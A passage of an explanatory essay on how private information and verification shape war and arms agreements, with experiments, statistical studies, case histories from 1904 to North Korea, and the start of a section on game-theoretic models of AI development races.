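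Anwar and Georgalos ran a similar experiment with 234 people, most of whom played against an AI chatbot, GPT-5.2. Players saw every move accurately. They cooperated in 49 percent of rounds without communication, 84 percent after one conversation at the start and 85 percent when they could talk before every round. Further conversation may have added so little because the chatbot usually began by cooperating and rarely defected first, which left few disputes to settle. When they could talk before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points less with a human partner than with the chatbot, though this gap had faded by the last few games.

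Players almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats of punishment only about half the time. They often left a defection unpunished even when they knew it was real, whereas Green and Porter's cartel survives because its members punish apparent cheating even when they expect that no one has cheated.

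## Statistical studies of disputes, weapons programmes and treaties

Researchers who study real disputes, unlike experimenters, usually don't know what each side is hiding, which makes the theory hard to test. If a fact about a country's strength appears in a public database, the country's rivals could probably have known it too. In *War Is in the Error Term*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that this limits what statistics can explain. If war depends on what states don't know about each other, two crises can look identical to a researcher even though one ends in a deal and the other in war. The cause of the difference ends up in the error term, the part of an outcome that a statistical model leaves unexplained.

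Researchers therefore use stand-ins, which are things they can measure that ought to rise or fall with private information.

### Evenly matched states, secret allies and satellites

In *Information, Power, and War*, Reed (2003) used a game with a single demand to argue that states know least about each other's minimum terms when they are about equally strong. Reed found more military disputes in his data between states that were nearly equal in strength.

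A simple calculation suggests why parity might matter. Suppose state A's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined forces, and state B's army may be 50 percent larger than it appears. If A has 100 units and B appears to have 100, A's chance of winning is either 50 or 40 percent. If B appears to have 10, it is either 91 or 87 percent. The same proportional uncertainty about B's army therefore changes A's chance of winning by ten points in the first case and four in the second. With war costs of 0.1 each, A would make the risky demand of an equal rival if the chance that B is strong is below one third, but of the much weaker rival only if that chance is below about one sixth.

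Parity is an imperfect stand-in for private information because it also creates shared uncertainty, which need not prevent a deal. Chicago Policy Review's page on the political scientist Robert Schub describes a former consensus that evenly matched states fight more often because they are unsure of the outcome, and introduces newer research that questions it. This challenge would fit Fearon's remark that shared uncertainty can make a deal more attractive. Parity may also be associated with disputes simply because weak states seldom challenge much stronger ones.

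In a 2016 study, Muhammet Bas and Schub measured hidden strength using secret alliances, which historians can now identify but which rivals were not supposed to know about. A state with a secret ally is stronger than it looks, so both sides can be optimistic. Bas and Schub found that conflict was more likely when secret allies gave the two sides different estimates of their relative power. Secret alliances are probably the measure closest to the theory, but governments don't form them at random. A state that already expects a war has more reason to seek a secret ally, and its rival may suspect the alliance anyway.

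Reconnaissance satellites reduce what states can hide, so they allow a test of whether less secrecy makes serious disputes less likely. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. Disputes with many casualties were significantly less likely if either state had these satellites, and the effect was strongest if both did. According to their summary for the Lowy Institute, the result held when they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

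It is less clear that better information about strength explains the effect. Early and Gartzke attributed much of it to the loss of surprise. An attacker that knows it is being watched expects to do worse in a war, even if neither side has changed its mind about who is stronger. Countries that can build spy satellites also differ from other countries in many ways, and a statistical model can adjust only for the differences that researchers have measured.

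States may also switch to forms of conflict that are harder to see from space. An article for Good Authority applying the study to Ukraine describes how Russia used unmarked soldiers there in 2014 to avoid an overt attack. Such a switch could count as peace in a study of high-casualty disputes.

### Whether attacks follow a programme's progress

Attacks on nuclear programmes are rare. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons, many of them during wars already under way. The survey predates the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Governments also considered attacks that they never made, including American plans against China in the early 1960s and Indian plans against Pakistan in the 1980s.

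*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers attacks on nuclear programmes that states carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted an attack as seriously considered if, for example, a leader authorised it or asked another country to help. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. They found no evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers.

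One of the study's proxies for perceived threat was a history of violent conflict between the two states. Its estimated effect was 2.845 in the model's units, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. According to FORRT's entry on the study, a team reproduced the estimate in 2020 from the original data and code but did not check whether other methods would change it.

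The finding on deterrence is harder to accept. Fuhrmann's survey includes cases where the likely consequences of an attack seem to have mattered. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences, and India held back partly because it feared condemnation. The prospect of such consequences may have little visible effect in the data if the rivals most able to retaliate also seem the most threatening.

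A history of conflict may help explain which programmes a state would attack, but it can't easily explain when. Bas and Coe argue that the timing depends on the programme's progress and on what intelligence agencies believe about it. In their model, the threatened state waits to attack until a weapon seems close to completion.

Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017) describes a study of 219 cases. A peacetime attack occurred in about 6 percent of cases when estimates put a nuclear weapon less than four years away, and in 1.9 percent when they put it further off. Serious consideration of an attack was more than 14 times as likely when the weapon seemed close.

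So estimated progress was linked much more strongly to talk of attacking than to actual attacks. This fits the model, in which even an imminent weapon does not justify a war that costs too much. But 6 percent of all 219 cases would be only 13 attacks, and the true number must be lower, so a few different decisions could change the ratio considerably.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. If a government that already wants to attack receives more alarming estimates, alarming estimates and attacks will be correlated even if the programme's progress has no influence on the decision to attack. The test uses the agencies' best estimate of the time remaining and does not account for how unsure they were about it. Two programmes that seem four years away would count the same even if one estimate could be wrong by six months and the other by three years.

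Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 fit the model less well. Fuhrmann notes that neither country was close to building a weapon, but that each had one main facility whose destruction would delay its programme. An attacker may therefore act early because the target will soon be harder to destroy, rather than because the weapon is nearly finished.

### How accurate the estimates were

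Researchers disagree about whether intelligence agencies tend to exaggerate nuclear programmes or to miss their progress. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of the study that Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published in 2014, covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop a bomb. The United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. Koch's *Weapons grade*, a report on Montgomery's research, counts nine overestimates among the 16.

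Montgomery attributes many of the errors to existing policy. For example, American warnings about North Korea became more ominous in the early 2000s as relations between the two countries worsened. The problem of cause and effect in Bas and Coe's test is therefore a practical concern.

Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He compared the Cold War records of American, British and East and West German intelligence and found that the American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while the continental European agencies were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

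Part of the disagreement may arise because Montgomery reports a number of countries and Bollfrass a share of estimates. If analysts judged a country's programme correctly in nine reports and exaggerated it in one, the country might be counted as a failure even though 90 percent of the reports were accurate. But this can't explain why the two disagree about which kind of error was more common.

The period matters too. Miller (2022), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80 percent of the 199 testable ones were correct. Miller's online appendix divides them by period:

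| Assessment | Right in 1957–58 | Right in 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Country would seek nuclear weapons | 14 of 32 (44%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Country would not | 7 of 11 (64%) | 92 of 105 (88%) |

In the 1950s, analysts made 18 false predictions that a country would seek nuclear weapons and four false predictions that it wouldn't. In the 1960s, they made eight and 13, respectively. An agency can therefore move from mostly exaggerating to mostly underestimating in a few years while becoming much more accurate overall.

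Miller attributes the improvement in assessments to learning from early failures. New spy satellites are a weaker explanation, although the United States introduced them in 1959, just before the improvement. They mostly photographed countries other than those for which assessments improved, and photographs are a poor guide to intentions.

The early analysts were also overconfident. In Miller's data, only six of the 14 assessments that analysts gave as certain in 1957 and 1958 were correct, compared with 29 of 31 in the 1960s. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among some 2,000 national security officials, explains why a single case can't prove overconfidence. A general who gives a 70 percent chance of victory and then loses may have judged badly or just been unlucky, so researchers have to compare many judgments with what happened.

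Overconfidence is a rival explanation for some of the disagreements that bargaining theorists attribute to private information. Two governments that both trust their own judgment too much can disagree about the odds of winning a war even if neither has private information.

Miller's results are about intentions, and they provide little evidence of how well an agency can estimate the time a determined state needs to finish a weapon. Many of the countries assessed were also friendly to the United States. West Germany and Japan alone account for 40 of the 199 assessments.

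In Bollfrass's comparison, progress was harder to estimate in large, complex programmes and in those that relied heavily on imports. Estimates tended to be better where international inspections were stricter, even though inspectors checked only declared sites. Analysts also learned from formal commitments, because the restrictions a government refused to accept suggested which options it wanted to keep. These findings are encouraging for arms agreements, although states with little to hide may also be the most willing to accept strict inspections.

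### Whether cheating ends agreements

In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) compare violations of several treaties and argue that people often misunderstand their effects. They write that cheating does not always end an agreement or prevent the next one. The consequences depend partly on how the other parties respond.

| Agreement | Violation or exit | What followed |
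|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | The Soviet Union built a forbidden radar | The treaty survived until the United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Russia violated it | The United States withdrew |
| Open Skies Treaty | The United States accused Russia of violations | The United States withdrew |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Syria used chemical weapons | No wave of violations by other states |
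| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | North Korea withdrew | No rush by other states to seek the bomb |

The United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty while their dispute over the radar was still open. Egel and Vaynman cite the SALT II limits on long-range weapons as another agreement that survived Soviet cheating. That example is weaker because the United States never ratified SALT II and gave Soviet violations as a reason for abandoning its limits in 1986.

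In these cases, neither suspicion nor proven cheating was enough to end an agreement. A government had to decide that it was better off outside, sometimes for unrelated reasons. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to build missile defences, long after the radar dispute was over, and left the Iran deal in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. However, Egel and Vaynman chose prominent examples to support an argument, so their comparison doesn't show what share of all agreements ended because of cheating.

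A state might stay in an agreement that its rival is violating because leaving would punish the violator but also give up information the agreement provides. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let its members fly over each other's territory to take photographs, and the United States used what it learned when it responded to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014. To avoid losing such information, some newer agreements allow penalties short of withdrawal. The Iran deal let the other parties restore sanctions and lift them again if Iran returned to compliance, which resembles the temporary punishments in Green and Porter's cartel.

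Kaplow (2014) used data on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation regime to test whether an institution's track record affects later compliance. He expected this effect where states comply on condition that others do, and he found strong support for it. An institution can therefore persist with low compliance even if no state tries to change its rules. Egel and Vaynman may be right that one violation seldom sets off a rush of violations by other states, but repeated violations could still weaken a treaty slowly.

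### Disputes and treaties that never happen

The results fit bargaining theory best where researchers have some record of what governments believed or hid, as they do for secret alliances and estimates of nuclear progress. Even in these cases, the data include only the situations that states allowed to develop.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state does not arm if detection is good enough. A dataset of weapons programmes would therefore include none from the places where detection works best. Among the programmes it did include, better detection might seem to do little to prevent war, even though it had already prevented the programmes that would have caused one.

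States also choose how much of their military strength to hide. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* models two states that start with no private information and decide how much to invest in their armed forces. Each has a reason to keep the other uncertain about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war. A correlation between secrecy and war could therefore partly reflect whatever made the states arm so heavily.

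Studies of signed treaties leave out agreements that were never signed, and these missing cases may matter more than the recorded ones. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals consider an arms agreement, and 40 never sign because they don't trust each other to comply. Of the 60 that sign, three later leave over suspected cheating and six for other reasons. A researcher who looked only at signed treaties would attribute a third of the failures to suspicion. Across all 100 pairs, however, suspicion prevented or ended 43 agreements, while other reasons ended six. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts missing cases of this kind, because states that can't find an acceptable form of inspection don't sign.

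## Case histories of wars and arms agreements

Databases of wars and treaties rarely record what a government was hiding, but archives, memoirs and captured recordings sometimes do. Historians can use these sources to study what one side knew that the other didn't, why it kept that secret, and whether disclosing it would have saved a deal. The last answer is always partly a guess, because nobody can rerun a crisis with better information.

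### Russia and Japan, 1904

In 1903 Russia and Japan negotiated over Korea and over Manchuria, a part of north-eastern China that Russian troops had occupied since 1900. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia conceded little. On 4 February 1904 Japan's leaders decided to go to war. Four days later their navy attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, and Japan won the war the following year.

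Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War to illustrate hidden strength. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at about fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances therefore added up to more than 100 percent.

If "almost certainly" means 90 percent, the two estimates add up to 1.4, so Russia and Japan could agree only if their combined losses from fighting would equal at least 0.4 of the value of the prize. If Russia had shared Japan's estimate, any losses from fighting would have left room for a deal.

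Japan was better informed than Russia. Its intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their army, which other powers had seldom seen fight. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, suggested that Russian contempt for the Japanese army may have come from Japan's deliberate secrecy. Britain, Japan's ally since 1902, had a better idea of Japanese strength.

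Fearon thought that Japan could not have corrected Russia's mistake both credibly and safely. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, is less pessimistic about such cases and points out that soldiers and leaders have often found credible ways to reveal their strength at little loss to themselves. In 1887, for example, the German chancellor Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador Germany's secret treaty with Austria during a difficult negotiation.

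Bismarck's treaty was no less useful once Russia had read it, but a surprise attack loses much of its value if the victim expects it. Fearon's argument is therefore stronger for Japan's war plan than for the quality of its army. Japan could have invited Russian officers to watch its troops train, or asked Britain to vouch for its army, though Russia might have discounted Britain's word because Britain was Japan's ally and also wanted Russia to back down.

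Russia would probably have made a better offer if it had known the true odds. Its leaders did not want a war in Asia, and most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise. It is less clear that Japan could have relied on one. The political scientists Philip Streich and Jack Levy reassessed the war by weighing private information against a commitment problem, and there is considerable evidence of the latter. Russia was strengthening its Pacific fleet and had nearly finished the Trans-Siberian Railway, which would let it send troops east much faster. In 1902 it had promised to withdraw from Manchuria in stages, but it missed a deadline the next year. Japan could see all of this. Even if Russia had made generous concessions in 1904, it might have taken them back a few years later.

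The chief of staff's condition, that Japan attack at once, suggests a further difficulty, the advantage of striking first. Fearon shows that when striking first improves a state's chances, a lasting deal has to give each side at least what it could expect to get from a surprise attack. Suppose Japan would win 50 percent of the time if it struck first and 35 percent of the time if Russia did, and each side would lose the equivalent of 5 percent of the prize by fighting. Japan then needs at least 45 percent of the prize and Russia at least 60 percent. These shares add up to 105 percent, so no deal can satisfy both sides, even though both know every number. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large. He thinks they more often narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes misjudging the other side more dangerous.

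Private information explains why Russia offered so little better than the approaching shift in power does, but the shift better explains why Japan didn't keep negotiating until Russia offered more.

### Iraq, 1990–2003

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and sent inspectors to check. Iraq obstructed them for years, and they left in 1998. In September 2002 Saddam Hussein agreed to readmit inspectors, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

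The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, then searched the country for the weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman's summary of its 2004 report, Iraq had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but planned to resume them once international sanctions ended. Iraq had therefore risked a war by failing to prove that it had no such weapons.

The American belief that Iraq was still arming rested mostly on Iraq's past behavior. Before 1991, Iraq had hidden the scale of its nuclear program from the United States. It then concealed most of its biological program until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Analysts concluded that Iraq was good at hiding things, so they expected to find little evidence even if the programs were active.

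The assumption that Iraq was skilled at concealment made it hard for a lack of evidence to change anyone's mind. Suppose an analyst starts with a 70 percent belief that Iraq is arming. If an active programme would leave visible traces half the time, a search that finds nothing should lower that belief to 54 percent. If Iraq is so skilled that an active programme would leave traces only 10 percent of the time, the same search should lower it only to 68 percent.

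In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) explain the invasion with their model of secret arming. A nuclear weapon would have protected Saddam from any attempt to remove him, while a war against an Iraq that did not yet have one looked easy after the victory of 1991. The attacks of September 11, 2001 made American leaders less confident that they would detect a threat in time. They could not rule out an Iraqi weapons programme, so they treated an unlikely danger as certain.

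Debs and Monteiro also explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which really did have a nuclear weapons programme. Suppose the harm to the United States would be 2 from a war against Iraq and 10 from Iraq acquiring a bomb. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance that Iraq will build a bomb is above 20 percent. North Korea could do great damage with conventional weapons, so the harm from a war there might be 12. The harm from a North Korean bomb might be only 6, because the United States had few good military options against North Korea anyway. With these numbers, the United States should not attack even if it is certain that North Korea will build a bomb.

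Coe and Vaynman note that while the UN was looking for weapons in Iraq, the United States was also helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Thorough inspections would have had to include Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him.

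Coe and Vaynman, relying largely on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly did not realise how serious this danger was to Saddam, and they took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

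David Lake's *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), the most sceptical account, concluded that private information was not an important obstacle, because each government had deceived itself. In a reply to Debs and Monteiro, Lake argued that Saddam didn't try harder to prove he had no active programmes, even when an invasion was almost certain, because he hoped that uncertainty about his weapons would deter Iran and prevent a rebellion by Iraq's Shia majority. The Iraq Survey Group had reached a similar conclusion. Lake also argued that the Bush administration ignored the cost of governing Iraq after the war.

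The three accounts lead to different answers about whether openness would have prevented the invasion:

| Account | Why there was no deal | What more openness by Iraq could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Debs and Monteiro | The United States could not rule out secret arming | Complete openness would have prevented war, but Iraq could not prove a negative |
| Coe and Vaynman | Inspections could help the United States to overthrow Saddam | Prevented war, but put Saddam's life and rule in danger |
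| Lake | Both governments held mistaken beliefs, and Saddam had other enemies to deter | Possibly little, if American leaders had already made up their minds |

The pattern of obstruction supports Coe and Vaynman's account of Saddam's motives over Lake's. If he had mainly wanted to keep Iran uncertain, he could have done so by obstructing visits to ordinary weapons factories. But the two motives are compatible, and recordings of officials worrying about the regime's security do not show that they were unconcerned about Iran.

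Coe and Vaynman are less convincing about how easily inspectors could have settled the matter. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group searched thoroughly at modest cost despite an insurgency. But the group worked in a country under American occupation and could question captured officials. It is hard to imagine any government, including Saddam's, giving foreign inspectors that much freedom. Even if inspectors had proved that Iraq had no weapons in 2003, they would have had to stay indefinitely, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes later.

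Lake objects that American officials were already convinced Iraq was arming. Debs and Monteiro reply that the officials were unsure whether it was, and feared they would not catch a future attempt in time. The reply is reasonable, but Debs and Monteiro also accept that the administration demanded an exceptionally high standard of proof. If no evidence Iraq could realistically have supplied would have met that standard, the standard matters more to the explanation than Iraq's private information does.

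The neglected cost of the occupation also matters. If a war against Iraq costs 8 instead of 2 in the earlier example, an attack is justified only if the chance of an Iraqi bomb is above 80 percent, rather than 20 percent. An honest estimate of the cost might have prevented the war even if the United States had learned nothing more about Iraq's weapons.

William Spaniel, in a guest post for the blog Duck of Minerva, thought Debs and Monteiro's logic fitted the case well until February 2003. Saddam confused the inspectors at every opportunity, and for years the United States had responded only with occasional air strikes. But Saddam then took credible steps to reopen negotiations, and the invasion went ahead anyway, so Spaniel argued that imperfect information could not explain the war. He also argued that inspectors can be useful even if they cannot search everywhere. If they watch the places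 where a weapons programme would be cheapest to run, a state that wants to cheat has to spend more, so a smaller concession is enough to make it comply.

Lake's disagreement with Debs and Monteiro is partly a matter of emphasis. Lake wrote that he agreed with them far more than he disagreed, and they accepted that misperception played a part in the war, though they did not think it was necessary for the war to occur. Lake also did not give up on bargaining theory. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) write that the view of war as a failure of bargaining has replaced the older idea that states simply seek victory.

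All three accounts assume that the United States invaded largely because of the weapons. Debs and Monteiro acknowledge that people still debate whether this was the real motive or a convenient argument. If Washington mainly wanted to remove Saddam, inspections could not have prevented the invasion.

### Battleships, armies and aircraft between the world wars

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the large warships of the main naval powers. The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what each government could see without the others' help.

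A battleship took years to build, usually in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers could report it long before it was finished. British, American and French officials thought it was nearly impossible to build one secretly. Spies could not tell whether a ship was slightly heavier than the naval treaties allowed, but the British Admiralty thought a large excess would be easy to notice. The treaties therefore needed no inspectors. Detecting a breakout took much less time than building the ships, so other navies had years to respond.

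For armies and air forces, governments worried more about how quickly a rival could turn civilians into soldiers than about hidden weapons. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and conscription gave a country a large reserve of trained men. A foreign observer might know exactly how many bombers France had but not how many it could have in six months.

Inspectors could have helped. The Allies sent inspectors to supervise Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought this had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any new agreement on armies or aircraft. Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered how weak it was. The minister in charge of the navy referred to the "bareness of the cupboard", and officials feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials did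 not want the Japanese to learn about the defences of the Philippines.

Unlike Japan in 1904, which hid its strength, Britain was hiding weakness. Russia might have been more cautious if it had known Japan's strength, but revealing Britain's weakness would have given France more reason to arm and might have given Germany less to fear. More openness could have made an arms agreement possible, but it could also have damaged the alliances meant to keep the peace.

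In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman report little support in the records for another possible explanation, that governments tried to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Each country tended to argue that the weapons it relied on were defensive, and the negotiators never agreed on a definition.

The naval limits restrained the building of large warships for more than a decade. They began to collapse when Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, a decision that better monitoring would not have prevented.

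### SALT I and the INF Treaty

A 1951 CIA report described the dilemma that the United States and the Soviet Union would face for the rest of the Cold War. Letting inspectors move more freely would make it harder for the Soviets to conceal things, but it would also expose more American secrets. The CIA recommended limits on inspection to protect those secrets, even though it thought only unrestricted inspection could ensure full disclosure by the Soviets.

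In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet Union refused. In private, American officials were little more enthusiastic, because Soviet inspectors might have learned about the design of American warheads. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, which limited long-range missile launchers without inspections.

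Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites. The United States became willing to rely on photographs from space and changed what it wanted to limit. Satellite photographs could be used to count underground silos and missile submarines, but not the missiles themselves, so SALT I limited launchers. The photographs also didn't show how many warheads each missile carried, and both countries went on to fit several warheads to each missile. An agreement that limits only what outsiders can see may lead countries to compete on weapons features that are hidden from view.

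Satellites are probably only part of the explanation. The United States had already been photographing the Soviet Union from space since 1960, so only the quality and frequency of the pictures improved between 1964 and 1972. The Soviet Union also had a separate reason to refuse a freeze in 1964, which was that it would have kept them behind the United States in weapons. By 1972 it had caught up in missile launchers.

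The INF Treaty of 1987 is a better test of inspections because it banned a whole class of missiles that satellites could not reliably track. Intermediate-range missiles were small, and their launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States called for inspections anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union objected that these would expose the strengths and weaknesses of its weapons.

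As a deal became more likely, the Americans realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter American factories. Critics in Washington called the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviets could have asked to inspect a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections.

The negotiators found a narrower method of inspection. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages but second stages of different dimensions. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage without opening the missile's container. Inspectors could then tell whether a banned missile was leaving without learning much about the permitted one. The Soviets later complained that some of the images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed,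 which suggests they had weighed the risk of revealing information carefully.

Marshal Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet General Staff, objected that inspections in Europe would reveal how weak and disorganised Soviet forces there were. Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, came to think that such discoveries would embarrass the armed forces without changing the balance of power, and that exposing military waste was even useful. By 1987 the Soviets were offering inspectors more access than the Americans wanted.

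This is good evidence that a government may keep secrets to protect officials rather than the country, but it also makes the theory harder to test. Coe and Vaynman judge how dangerous inspections were from what leaders said about them, and leaders who want a treaty for other reasons have a motive to decide that inspections are harmless. Gorbachev, for example, wanted to spend less on weapons and improve relations with the West. The scanner is stronger evidence for the theory because it reduced what inspectors could learn whether or not anyone wanted an agreement.

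### North Korea's second route to a bomb

In the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could watch the site. In return, the United States agreed to arrange for two power reactors that would be harder to misuse, and for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

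A country can also make a bomb from enriched uranium, which needs no reactor and is easier to hide. In October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret enrichment programme. They reported that North Korean officials had admitted to it, but North Korea then denied this. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, restarted its reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear device in 2006.

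The scale of North Korea's uranium enrichment work was more uncertain than its existence. The CIA told Congress in November 2002 that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. In 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies had only medium confidence that the programme still existed. North Korea settled the question in 2010 by showing visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant.

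If North Korea had revealed everything in 2002, it would have confirmed that it was cheating, but it might also have shown that a uranium bomb was still years away. The inspectors at Yongbyon were guarding about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for several bombs and could be processed in months. The response to the slow and uncertain uranium danger therefore removed the restraint on plutonium, a faster danger that everybody already knew about. If the United States had kept the plutonium freeze and bargained separately over enrichment, it might have delayed the first North Korean bomb, though North Korea could have taken this as a sign that cheating worked.

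The agreement also had problems besides the dispute over enrichment. Construction of the promised reactors was years behind schedule, many members of Congress had disliked the deal from the start, and President Bush had named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil" nine months before the confrontation. Each side already had reason to doubt that the other would deliver. It is hard to tell whether an agreement without these problems would have survived the same discovery.

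### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's sponsors, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme.

Other governments had reason to suspect the Soviet biological weapons programme long before they had proof of it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist from the programme defected to Britain in 1989 and described its size. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in violation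 of the convention.

The Biological Weapons Convention survived both the suspicion and the proof of Soviet cheating. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, largely because it saw little military use for them given its nuclear weapons. Discovering that the Soviets were cheating gave it no reason to start again. It could protest and press for access to Soviet laboratories without leaving the convention.

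The Agreed Framework depended much more on an exchange than the Biological Weapons Convention did. North Korea got fuel and reactors for keeping its plutonium programme frozen, so the United States had something it could immediately withhold. North Korea also had more to gain from cheating successfully, because a first nuclear weapon would have made it far more secure against an American attack. The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so its hidden stocks of anthrax made less difference to the balance of power, although they could have killed a great many people.

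These differences fit the models of imperfect monitoring, in which a deal depends on what each side would gain by cheating and lose by ending it. They also show why a treaty's survival is a poor measure of its success. The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force, but it did not stop the largest known violator. The Agreed Framework kept North Korea from producing more plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years before it collapsed.

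After the Cold War, there was a chance to add inspections to the convention. According to the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whom Coe and Vaynman quote, the United States declined to pursue it, mainly to protect its own research on defences against biological attack. American officials remained unsure through the 1990s whether the Russian programme had ended, but they preferred that doubt to letting foreign inspectors into American laboratories.

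### What a few cases can establish

One well-documented exception is enough to disprove a universal claim. Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had no banned weapons, so obstruction does not prove that a state is hiding them. The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force even though the Soviet Union was strongly suspected of violating it and Russia later admitted the violation, so doubt about compliance does not always end a treaty.

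Case histories are much less useful for estimating how often something happens. A theory that fits only 55 percent of all cases still has about a 5 percent chance of fitting all five cases in a random sample. Researchers also tend to pick famous cases with good records rather than sample at random, and the Russo-Japanese War and the Iraq War became famous because bargaining failed.

Gartzke points out in *War Is in the Error Term* that the uncertainty behind wars must also exist between states that settle their disputes peacefully. Governments have probably misjudged each other as badly as Russia misjudged Japan in 1904 and still reached a deal. To find out how dangerous such misjudgements are, researchers would need to compare these peaceful crises with the wars, but historians have had less reason to study the peaceful ones.

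Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this problem by including negotiations that failed, such as the 1964 freeze and the interwar talks on aircraft. They also point out that the arms races they cover account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but a large share of spending can come from a few cases. The same two governments conducted the talks on the freeze, SALT I and both rounds of the INF negotiations, and they could use what they had learned from earlier talks in later ones.

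The surviving evidence is also uneven. Researchers can listen to Saddam's private meetings because the forces that defeated him captured the recordings. No comparable collection exists for North Korea, so researchers have to guess much more about its motives for enriching uranium. Case histories also can't include violations that were never discovered. If no Soviet scientist had defected and Yeltsin had said nothing, the Biological Weapons Convention might now look like an agreement that both superpowers had kept.

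## Models of AI races: whether knowing a rival's capability helps

Past wars and treaties are a limited guide to a race in which a careless winner could harm every country, including its own. Several researchers have modeled such races, in which rivals can give up safety for speed. Some of the models vary what the rivals know about each other, and more knowledge does not always make the race safer.

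### A race that the best performer always wins

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The team with the best performance wins and deploys its AI. The winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would harm everyone.

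A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus the enmity between them. With an enmity of 0.9, a rival's safe win is worth 0.1 to the team, which is little better than a disaster.

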